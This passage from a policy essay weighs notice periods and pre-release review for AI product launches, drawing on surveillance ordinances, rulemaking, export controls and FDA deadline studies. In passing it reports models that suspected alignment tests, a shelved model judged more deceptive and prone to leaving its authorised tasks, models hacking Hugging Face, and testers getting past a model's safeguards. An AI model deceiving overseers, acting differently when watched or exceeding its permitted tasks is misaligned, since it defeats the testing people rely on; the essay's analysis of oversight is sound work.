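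Where elected officials do get a vote, notice seems to change some decisions. In Somerville, Massachusetts, the police withdrew requests for licence plate readers and video analysis software after councillors pushed back, according to Restore the Fourth's *Surveillance Oversight Ordinances*. In nearby Cambridge, the prospect of such a law ended a planned partnership between the police and Amazon's Ring. Restore the Fourth campaigns for these laws, so it has a reason to highlight successes. New York City's law is a clear failure. *Surveillance report*, by Hogan Lovells, the law firm that worked with S.T.O.P., calls it the weakest and says the police barely complied.

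Notice is also less useful when the documents come late. In March 2026 the Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) recommended changes to a proposed police video programme before the city council considered it. The board had received the supplier's contract only two weeks before the council meeting.

### Official statistics

Governments go further with official statistics by setting the release date before anyone knows the figures. Under Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics, government statisticians should publish a calendar for the year ahead and give exact dates at least four weeks in advance where they can. In the United States, a directive from the Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to schedule the main economic indicators a year at a time. A minister who expects bad unemployment figures therefore can't quietly hold them back until a bigger story distracts the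 public. When a government shutdown delayed the US jobs report for September 2025 by nearly seven weeks, anyone could see from the published schedule that it was late.

This works for monthly figures because statisticians set the release date long before they know what the figures will show. A developer usually knows what its product does before it picks a date. The closest equivalent would be to allow controversial launches only on fixed days, such as the first Tuesday of each month. A developer could then choose only the month, and watchdogs could plan their work. But watchdogs would also face a whole month's controversial launches on one day, which would help any developer that wanted its own launch to get less attention.

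### How agencies use the rules

US agencies have for decades had to give public notice of proposed rules and accept comments on them. Potter (2014), in *Writing the Rules of the Game*, points out that the agencies run this procedure themselves, although Congress designed it to restrain them.

The law sets no minimum length for the comment period. A 1993 executive order recommended at least 60 days in most cases, but comment periods varied widely in length across the 5,090 proposals that Potter collected from 2000 to 2010. An agency can also choose a start date so that the period overlaps with a congressional recess. It can decide how people may comment too, and in 2008 the Department of the Interior refused to accept emails about one last-minute rule.

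Agencies sometimes want a long comment period. Potter argued that it can help an agency gather allies, which makes it harder for Congress to interfere. In 2011 an official from the Environmental Protection Agency defended planned limits on mercury from power plants by telling the House that the agency had received more than 800,000 supportive comments. A developer could similarly use a notice period to line up customers and charities to praise a feature while critics were still testing it. Meta's idea of starting with blind users would have suited such a campaign.

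Potter described further tactics in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), an interview about her book *Bending the Rules*. Agencies write longer and less readable proposals when interest groups are watching closely and a court challenge is likely. They also consult more when they expect helpful comments and less when they expect harmful ones. Potter isn't very worried by this, because officials are experts and tend to be more moderate than members of Congress. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a company protecting its own product.

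A fixed notice period also can't stop a developer from waiting for a more favorable time to launch. In *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), Potter followed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. Rules moved significantly more slowly when the president, Congress or the courts were likely to disagree with the agency, and the complexity of the rules didn't explain the delay. The agencies seemed to be waiting for the political climate to improve. A developer could likewise delay a finished feature until its critics were busy with a crisis, and only then give its thirty days' notice.

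### Designing a rule for AI

Most American proposals from 2026 do not call for a public waiting period. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, would let developers publish their reports on launch day, as California's law does. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory safety vetting of models before release. Anthropic called in June for binding regulation that goes beyond transparency, according to Quartz (2026). An executive order by President Trump provides only for voluntary government access to models before release. A notice rule for AI would have to borrow from other fields, and Meta's face recognition feature, NameTag, is a good test of each option.

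The hardest choice is what should trigger a notice. A rule based on computing power would miss NameTag. The FRONTIER Act probably would too, because it counts a new feature as a substantial modification only if the feature calls for an assessment of catastrophic risk. Using size as the test is also risky, since a dialysis deal worth a few million dollars could still create a local monopoly.

A better trigger would be a list of things a product can do, such as identifying strangers, altering pictures of real people or continuously recording a screen. That list would cover NameTag, Grok's image editing and Recall, but such a list is easy to write after the fact. The next harmful feature may be one nobody has thought of, so an authority would need the power to add to the list.

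Definitions also take time to settle. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

Companies will also look for ways around the trigger. In a "reverse acquihire", a company hires another firm's key staff and licenses its technology without formally buying the firm, which may avoid a merger notice. In March 2026 the antitrust authorities asked for comments on whether their rules should cover such deals. Meta could similarly leave face recognition out of its app and let another company's app add it to the glasses. The rule should therefore apply to any developer that enables a listed function, whoever supplies the software.

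The effect of a notice also depends on who sees it. A confidential filing about NameTag would have alerted officials but none of the 64 organisations that later signed a letter against it. A developer could publish a short notice that the glasses will identify people in view without giving away engineering secrets, and send test results and security details only to officials. The FRONTIER Act is a useful model because it would let developers black out sensitive passages in their public reports but require them to justify each deletion and give officials the full text.

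Notices should go on an official register, not just on the developer's website, since San Francisco's departments often failed to post their own documents on time. The register could also email anyone who had signed up for a topic. If such alerts raised the chance of spotting a filing on a busy day from 2% to 4%, the chance of spotting it within thirty busy days would rise from 45% to 71%. Doubling the notice period would help critics about as much.

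Thirty days' notice seems reasonable for most features. It leaves time for somebody to notice the filing and for a two-week review, and four weeks were enough for critics of Recall. A model with downloadable weights might justify sixty days, because the developer can't withdraw it after release. The cost depends on when the developer can file. For a product that earns $3 million a week, a thirty-day delay would cost about $13 million, but a developer that filed while it was still testing would lose much less.

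A notice period needs a separate rule for holidays. Potter cites a study that found the Environmental Protection Agency tended to announce awards early in the week, and enforcement actions and regulatory changes on Fridays and before holidays. Suppose a developer files notice on Friday 11 December 2026 and launches 30 days later. Critics would have 18 working days to respond, or ten if they took the two weeks around Christmas and New Year off. The simplest solution is to pause the notice period for those two weeks. Pausing it for every election campaign would be impractical, because one is nearly always under way somewhere in the world.

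Developers will often change a product after filing notice. If every change restarted the notice period, they would avoid fixing problems critics had found. If no change did, they could file a harmless description and launch something else. A sensible rule would restart the period only when a change adds a risk. Under that rule, the period would restart if Meta gave notice of a NameTag that recognised only people the wearer had already met and then extended it to strangers, but not if Meta added a warning light.

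Notices should also expire. Otherwise a developer could file for everything it might launch, wait until critics had lost interest, and still choose any launch date it wanted. Meta could have filed a notice for NameTag in January 2026, when the code reached people's phones, and switched the feature on during the November elections. A rule could require the developer to name a launch date and file again if it missed that date by more than two weeks.

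Small-scale tests need an exemption, or developers would have trouble finding faults before launch. But Meta planned to release NameTag first at a conference for the blind, and a broad exemption would have let it do so without notice. An exemption might instead require the consent of everyone the test affects. That requirement would be harder to meet for NameTag, which exposes the faces of everyone a volunteer looks at, than for Recall, which mostly exposes the volunteer's own screen.

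Under a rule like this, Meta would have had to announce NameTag about a month before anyone could use it. The leak gave critics far more time than that, so notice would have added little. It matters more for the next feature of this kind, because those plans might not leak.

### Objections

A notice period would reveal products to rivals early. This would especially hurt a small company whose main asset is a new idea, because a larger competitor could announce something similar before the launch. But a competitor that reads a one-paragraph description still has to build the product, and every company would see its rivals' notices too. Many companies already announce products weeks before selling them, as Microsoft did with Recall.

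Attackers could also read the register and prepare, but they couldn't attack the product until it was available, and defenders would have the same time to prepare. When secrecy matters for security, the rule could follow the FRONTIER Act, which would let a developer delay its public report on a confidential launch if it sent the report to officials first.

A notice period must not delay security fixes. If a flaw lets thieves read users' messages, a thirty-day wait would leave those users exposed. The rule could let developers release urgent fixes at once and file notice within a day. Because a developer might slip a new feature into an "urgent" update, the exception should cover only changes that remove or restrict something. San Francisco gave departments 60 days to report an emergency use and did not require them to post the reports online. AI developers should have to report faster, and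 their reports should be public.

Trivial filings could also bury the important ones. If a first look at a filing takes half a day, 200 filings a month would take 100 working days, and a watchdog group with three analysts has only about 60 analyst days a month. Developers might file too much out of caution, or to hide one controversial feature among many dull ones. Long, unreadable filings like the proposals Potter studied would make this worse.

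A notice system can work even if most filings lead to nothing. In merger review, 92% of reported deals prompt no investigation or request for information. But people are paid to read merger notices. A register meant for volunteers needs a narrow trigger for filing, a strict word limit and some way to sort the filings. San Jose sorts uses of surveillance technology by risk. Low-risk uses need little review, while high-risk uses go through public comment and a council vote. San Francisco's auditors recommended a similar approach, but the city's supervisors rejected it, saying that the city already considered risk in practice and that treating every technology as risky promoted consistency.

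The most serious objection is that notice is pointless if nobody can stop the launch. In the year to September 2025, the US authorities acted against 18 mergers, and companies abandoned or restructured 8 of them before the authorities went to court. But those companies knew that the authorities could sue. San Francisco's supervisors can likewise vote no, whereas a critic of an AI product can usually only complain.

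Sometimes an existing law gives objectors the power that notice alone does not. With a month's notice of NameTag, lawyers in Illinois and Texas could have used those states' faceprint laws to prepare a case before launch. Notice can also make later lawsuits easier to win, because a company that ignored a specific written warning can hardly claim that nobody foresaw the harm. Public pressure may be enough on its own, as it was with Recall. But a company that sells only an undressing app could file its notice, ignore the objections and launch when the month ended.

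## Would review before release help?

A notice period gives critics time, but they still have to find the problem themselves and persuade somebody to act. Pre-deployment review pays testers to look for problems. They keep working through an election, so a developer gains much less by launching in a busy week. This kind of routine inspection, known as police-patrol oversight, costs far more than waiting for complaints.

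How much a review achieves depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. Reviewers with testing access can use the product before the public can, sometimes with its safeguards switched off. An adviser can tell the developer what to fix, but the developer may ignore the advice. A reviewer with the power to block a release can keep the product off the market until satisfied.

Suppose a reviewer finds on Tuesday that a pair of smart glasses can identify strangers, and the company plans to launch them on Thursday. If the reviewer can only test the product, the reviewer knows about the problem but the launch goes ahead. If the reviewer can also advise the company, the company knows too and can't claim later that nobody warned it. Only the power to block a release stops Thursday's launch. A reviewer without that power could publish its findings and hope that watchdogs object, but this would again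 depend on public attention. The FDA's Friday drug alerts attracted less coverage even though experts had done the work.

### Voluntary tests in the United States

The US government's arrangements for access and advice are voluntary. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a small unit of the Commerce Department, then called the US AI Safety Institute, test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official page from its parent institute, NIST, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and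 focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

On 2 June 2026 Trump issued an executive order that added a second layer of testing, run by national security agencies. *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, describes how it should work. The agencies set classified benchmarks to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is likely to qualify and, if so, give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The government can also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, so that operators of critical infrastructure can use it to strengthen their defences before attackers get it.

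An earlier draft of the order specified 90 days. Thirty days may be enough for a focused set of hacking tests, but that is the maximum, so a developer could hand over a model five days before launch and still say it had taken part. The order does not require a licence or tests, or give the government a veto, and developers keep control of the release date.

The administration finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official confirmed only that the framework was final and that industry partners would meet at the White House to discuss it. On 10 September CBS News reported that the White House still had not published it.

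The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for information on the Trump administration's AI testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. By early November, the White House's cyber office had still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't check how many developers take part, what they hand over or what happens when a model does badly.

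On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord, another voluntary arrangement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among the accord's terms. Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies comply.

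### A block without a review

Anthropic had just released two models, Mythos 5 and the weaker Fable 5, which ordinary customers could use. On 12 June, ten days after disclaiming any veto, the government in effect used one. The Commerce Department ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

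On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. Four days later Anthropic announced that the controls had been relaxed and that Fable 5 was coming back worldwide, Fortune (2026) reported.

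All this began when Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, complained to senior officials that people could get round the models' safeguards and use them to find and exploit software flaws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon's contact was the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. The complaint had an effect within days because Amazon could reach a cabinet member. The Midas Project waited months for any visible response to its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

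The episode is good evidence that the US government can stop a model when it wants to, but poor evidence that it can do so reliably. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The order's legal basis is also doubtful. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet wasn't an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power to restrict such access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

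Defenders of the order have looked for other legal grounds. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that each answer from a model might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. But a Harvard Law Review essay objects that the letter targeted the models themselves and named no such items. A review system based on a power that a court might take away would be unreliable, since developers and watchdogs can't tell what would trigger that power or what it covers.

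### Britain, China and California

Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly eight times the budget of its American counterpart, but it too tests models by agreement with developers and can't block a launch. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the American testers got past the built-in safeguards in most of their attempts, using methods that were already public. Anthropic could have acted on the findings before launch, but the institutes didn't publish them until about four weeks after the release, too late for the public to do the same.

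Tests like these are becoming harder to interpret. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the British institute reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This doesn't prove that the suspicion made it behave better. But a model may behave differently when it doesn't suspect a test, and reviewers can't measure that difference with tests the model suspects.

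China has a compulsory system. Since August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion has had to carry out a security assessment and file details with the authorities. In practice, it cannot launch the service until the internet regulator accepts the filing. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. A 2024 technical standard sets numerical tests, including that a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

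Clear thresholds make the Chinese rules more predictable than the American export order. But much of the testing concerns political content, and a company can fail for letting users criticise the government. The rules also exempt models a company uses only internally. China's experience shows that a state can require approval for hundreds of AI services without shutting down the industry, but it doesn't show that approval makes people safer.

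California may go further than Washington. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations from officials and four outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require them to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. They could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

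The independent testing is the most important change for watchdogs. A company would have to meet a standard written by others and be tested by someone else, whereas under SB 53 it follows its own framework. The headline recommendations leave open whether a failed test would automatically stop a launch. A shutdown order could stop a product after launch, but it couldn't recall what users had already saved, as with Grok's images.

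California already has some of the legal framework in place. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed one law creating a register of AI auditors and another, SB 813, on independent verification organisations. A California State Assembly analysis describes a bill under which a commission would set minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety. Only specially qualified auditors could assess a model against the safety standards. The commission would also write procedures for suspending auditors, which matters because companies will be tempted to hire the most lenient one. The November recommendations are not yet law.

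### What would each system catch?

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the federal framework tests models' hacking abilities. It would not affect a face recognition feature such as NameTag or an image editor like Grok's, because recognising strangers and editing images don't involve hacking. The table applies each review system to three kinds of launch, assuming that the developer cooperates where cooperation is voluntary.

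| System | Can it block? | Model skilled at hacking | Sexualised photo edits | Face recognition in glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US voluntary tests | No | Yes | No | No |
| US export controls | Yes, if courts allow it | Yes, after a warning | No | No |
| UK tests | No | Yes | Possibly | No |
| China's filing rules | Yes | Probably not | Possibly | No |
| California's proposals | Unclear | Probably | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |

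The British institute's work covers criminal misuse, which could include some image abuse. China's content tests include violations of people's rights over their own image. Neither was designed for a feature that lets anyone edit a stranger's photo, so they would probably miss the abuse it allows.

Developers have most reason to choose their timing carefully when they launch optional features. But governments have built their reviews around catastrophic or national security risks, which are associated with new flagship models. Existing review is therefore strongest for launches that would attract plenty of attention anyway.

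A made-up example suggests how much the reviewer's remit matters. Suppose developers make 100 harmful launches a year and the remit covers 30 of them. The reviewer finds the problem in 80% of those, or 24, and developers fix three quarters of the problems found, so review prevents 18 harmful launches. Finding every problem within the remit would raise that to about 22, and the power to require fixes would raise it to 24. Doubling the remit, with nothing else changed, would raise it to 36.

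Doubling the remit takes more staff, and testers skilled at simulating cyberattacks may know little about stalking. But a government that only hired better cyberattack testers would still miss most of the launches in the example.

Review at launch also comes too late to prevent harm during development. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face before anyone outside the company could use them. California's plan for independent testing at every stage and its power to order a shutdown would both cover such models, while a review system that starts 30 days before release would not.

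### When the developer is the reviewer

The clearest recent case of a review stopping a launch is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI planned to release in October 2026 but shelved after internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's alignment standards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

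This suggests that a company in a close race may sometimes hold back a flagship model. It also shows that testers can find problems serious enough to stop a release before the public has seen anything.

However, OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. California was already investigating it over the Hugging Face hack, and releasing another model with known alignment problems would have been reckless legally as well as technically. OpenAI also had a successor on the way, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November, so the decision set the company back about a month.

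The company also wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. In February it interpreted an ambiguous safety rule in favour of launching GPT-5.3-Codex. In September it decided against launching. Both decisions may have been right, but outsiders hear about a failed model only if the company or a leaker tells them. They may never learn that a model passed because somebody relaxed the standard. An outside reviewer with the same test results would at least not lose sales by blocking a launch.

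### Time pressure at the drug regulator

Professional reviewers don't depend on news coverage to learn about a product, but their attention may also vary because they have deadlines, holidays and a backlog. Drug approval is a good place to check this, because the FDA has reviewed new drugs for decades and the harm from a bad decision eventually shows up in public records.

In the early 1990s an FDA review often took about two years. Patients and companies complained, and in 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Companies pay fees that fund more reviewers, and in return the FDA aims to decide most applications by a fixed deadline, originally 12 months for a standard drug and six for an urgent one. A drug isn't approved automatically if the FDA misses the deadline, and the agency can meet the deadline by sending the company a list of faults rather than an approval. But missing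 many deadlines would put the fees at risk when the law next came up for renewal in Congress.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. After the law that set the deadlines took effect, approvals clustered just before them, and the drugs approved in those two months later had more safety problems.

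| Later problem | Odds, compared with other approvals | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| Given the most serious type of warning | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer dropped at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

Suppose 2% of drugs approved at other times are later withdrawn for safety reasons. The odds in the first row are 5.5 times as high for the deadline drugs, so about 10% of them would be withdrawn. The margin of error is wide, from under 3% to about 36%, because regulators withdraw so few drugs that a handful of cases can change the result.

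In a letter to the journal, FDA staff disputed some of the data. The pattern may also have an innocent explanation, since drugs with worrying test results take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, but this doesn't explain a cluster of problems just before the deadline very well, because the most worrying drugs should run past it. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers should be arguing about the doubtful cases.

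Reviewers also seem to rush when no law requires them to. Cohen, Gurun and Li found that drug approvals surge in December in several countries, which they compare to clearing one's desk before a break. Drugs approved in these surges later had more reports of side effects, including hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. The association was strongest for the drugs reviewed fastest.

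Approvals rise before each country's own major holidays, which suggests that regulators are causing the surge. Company financial years are a less likely cause, because companies that sell drugs worldwide don't set their accounts around each country's holidays. The US government's budget year ends in September, so it can't explain the December surge either. Companies may still contribute by submitting applications at certain times or pressing for an answer, especially in the fastest reviews.

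Review before release reduces strategic timing but does not eliminate it. A developer with a doubtful model could give it to testers on 24 November, two days before Thanksgiving, so that a 30-day review ended on Christmas Eve. It could also submit the model at the same time as its rivals submit theirs. If a team that can properly test two models in a month receives four at once, each gets half the usual attention.

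The FDA's experience suggests a few precautions. The review period could start only when the testers have everything they need, and pause over major holidays, as a notice period could. Reviewers should be able to extend a review if they write down why. Most importantly, the launch should wait until the reviewers have finished. Under the June order, the developer can launch when the access period ends, so any government delay benefits the developer.

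### The cost of delay

Developers' most common objection to review is that it holds back useful products. OpenAI called its restricted release of GPT-5.6 a "short-term step" and said that the government's reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in making this objection, but it has merit, because the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous also made it useful for finding and fixing security flaws. When the model went offline, people using it for defence lost access along with those misusing it, and the government let organisations that protect critical infrastructure regain access first.

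Drug reviewers face a related problem. Everyone can see the mistake if they approve a drug that kills people, but if they spend an extra year on a drug that would have saved people, the patients who die in the meantime rarely make the news. Officials who want to avoid blame may therefore be too slow. Deadlines are meant to correct this, but the FDA studies suggest they can make reviewers rush their decisions.

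The delay matters less if reviewers examine only high-risk launches. Suppose developers make 100 launches a year, one of which will cause $2 billion of harm, and a 30-day review of that launch has a 50% chance of preventing the harm. Each review costs the developer $13 million in lost sales, as in the earlier example of a thirty-day notice period. A rough screening flags 20 launches as risky, with an 80% chance that the harmful one is among them.

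| | Review all 100 | Review the riskiest 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | $1.3 billion | $260 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $1 billion | $800 million |
| Net benefit | −$300 million | $540 million |

Screening keeps four fifths of the protection at a fifth of the cost. But it works only if officials can recognise risky launches from a description. They might have classed Grok's image editing as safe because it sounded like another photo tool.

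Developers can also reduce the delay by giving testers early versions while they finish the product, so that the testers then need to check only what has changed. This is easier for a company that trains one flagship model a year and can plan for a review than for one that releases something every few weeks and would always be under review.

A national review also affects people who have no say in it. Semafor reported that European officials and other US allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. That is a reason for governments to share results, but a weak one for the United States to review less.

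### Captured reviewers

Reviewers who deal with the same few companies every week may come to share the companies' views. They may hope for jobs there or rely on the companies for information. When testing is voluntary, reviewers also have a stronger reason to be lenient, because a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating.

CAISI has a divided mission. It tests American companies' models for danger, but it is also supposed to be the industry's main point of contact in government and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other countries. If it reports that an American model is dangerous, it gives foreign governments an argument for regulating that model.

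The centre's staff were also recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story based on accounts from two former officials. Critics fear that someone could alter or tone down the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being close to the president could bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, since the centre could gain influence by becoming more agreeable.

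Review can also give large companies an advantage over small ones. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the biggest developers had read the federal framework while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that know the test can design their models to pass it, while those that don't may spend months preparing for the wrong thing or stay out of the market.

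Fixed, published criteria would help with most of this. If a rule bars a model from giving working instructions for a listed type of attack in more than one of 1,000 attempts, a friendly official has less room to pass a weak result. The government could publish the threshold and keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train on them. But a model can meet fixed criteria, such as the exact refusal rates in China's standard, and still be dangerous in a way that nobody thought to measure. Reviewers therefore need some freedom to raise a new risk, provided that they explain it publicly.

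Regulators can also be captured through their funding. The FDA relies heavily on fees from the companies it oversees, which they pay whether or not it approves their drugs. This is better than letting a company choose and pay its own reviewer, and Illinois has a similar safeguard for its auditors, whose pay can't depend on the result. But the FDA's fees came with review deadlines, so funding can change how reviewers work even when it doesn't depend on any single decision.

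### Who watches the reviewer?

Secrecy makes regulatory capture harder to detect. If the government ignores a watchdog's complaint about a launch, the watchdog at least knows it was ignored, but when a secret reviewer misses a problem or keeps quiet about it, there may be nobody else who knows enough to complain. The public might even be worse off than with no review, because a developer could say that the government had tested its product and reporters might stop looking for problems.

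The United States has moved towards secrecy during 2026. In June, officials reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing centre to stop publishing reports on leading models' capabilities (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt may not have covered everything, since the centre's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the halt was reported. Still, ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August.

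There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A report explaining how to get a model to write working attack code would help criminals, and classified tests may use intelligence about real weapons programmes. But neither reason rules out a one-page summary on launch day covering the number of models tested, how long the testers had, whether they found a serious problem and whether the developer fixed it before launch.

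The drug studies support publishing even more information. Researchers outside the FDA could discover that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems only because approval dates, withdrawals and warnings were public. If AI reviewers rush before Christmas in 2027, researchers will need similar records to detect it.

Publishing the reviewer's findings also lets watchdogs do what they do best, which is to ask why a model went on sale with a fault the reviewer had found. A campaign group of three analysts could never have collected that evidence itself. The reviewer should have to publish on a fixed schedule, so that neither it nor the developer can pick a day when few people will notice.

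### Too few testers

People qualified to review these models well could earn far more at the companies they test. CAISSI gets $10 million a year. Segreto counted 23 flagship models released in the first half of 2026. At that pace, if the centre tested every flagship and did nothing else, it would have about $217,000 per model for salaries, computing and outside experts. Serious testing of a single dangerous ability can take a specialist team weeks.

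The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired one director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of the parent institute took over as acting director, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). The June order made the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly responsible for setting up the classified tests, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, notes that the administration has cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

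This objection is strong against the American system as it stands, but more money and political will could fix the problem. If ten large developers each paid $10 million a year, the centre would have eleven times its present budget. That fee would be 2% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. Even OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may want a stronger reviewer, or it may prefer one federal reviewer to several demanding states.

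Independent auditors could provide more testers, as California intends, and AI tools could do some of the routine testing. Governments would still need officials who understand the results well enough to argue with a developer. Until a government has enough of these officials, it would probably do better to test a few high-risk launches thoroughly than to approve every launch after a superficial check.
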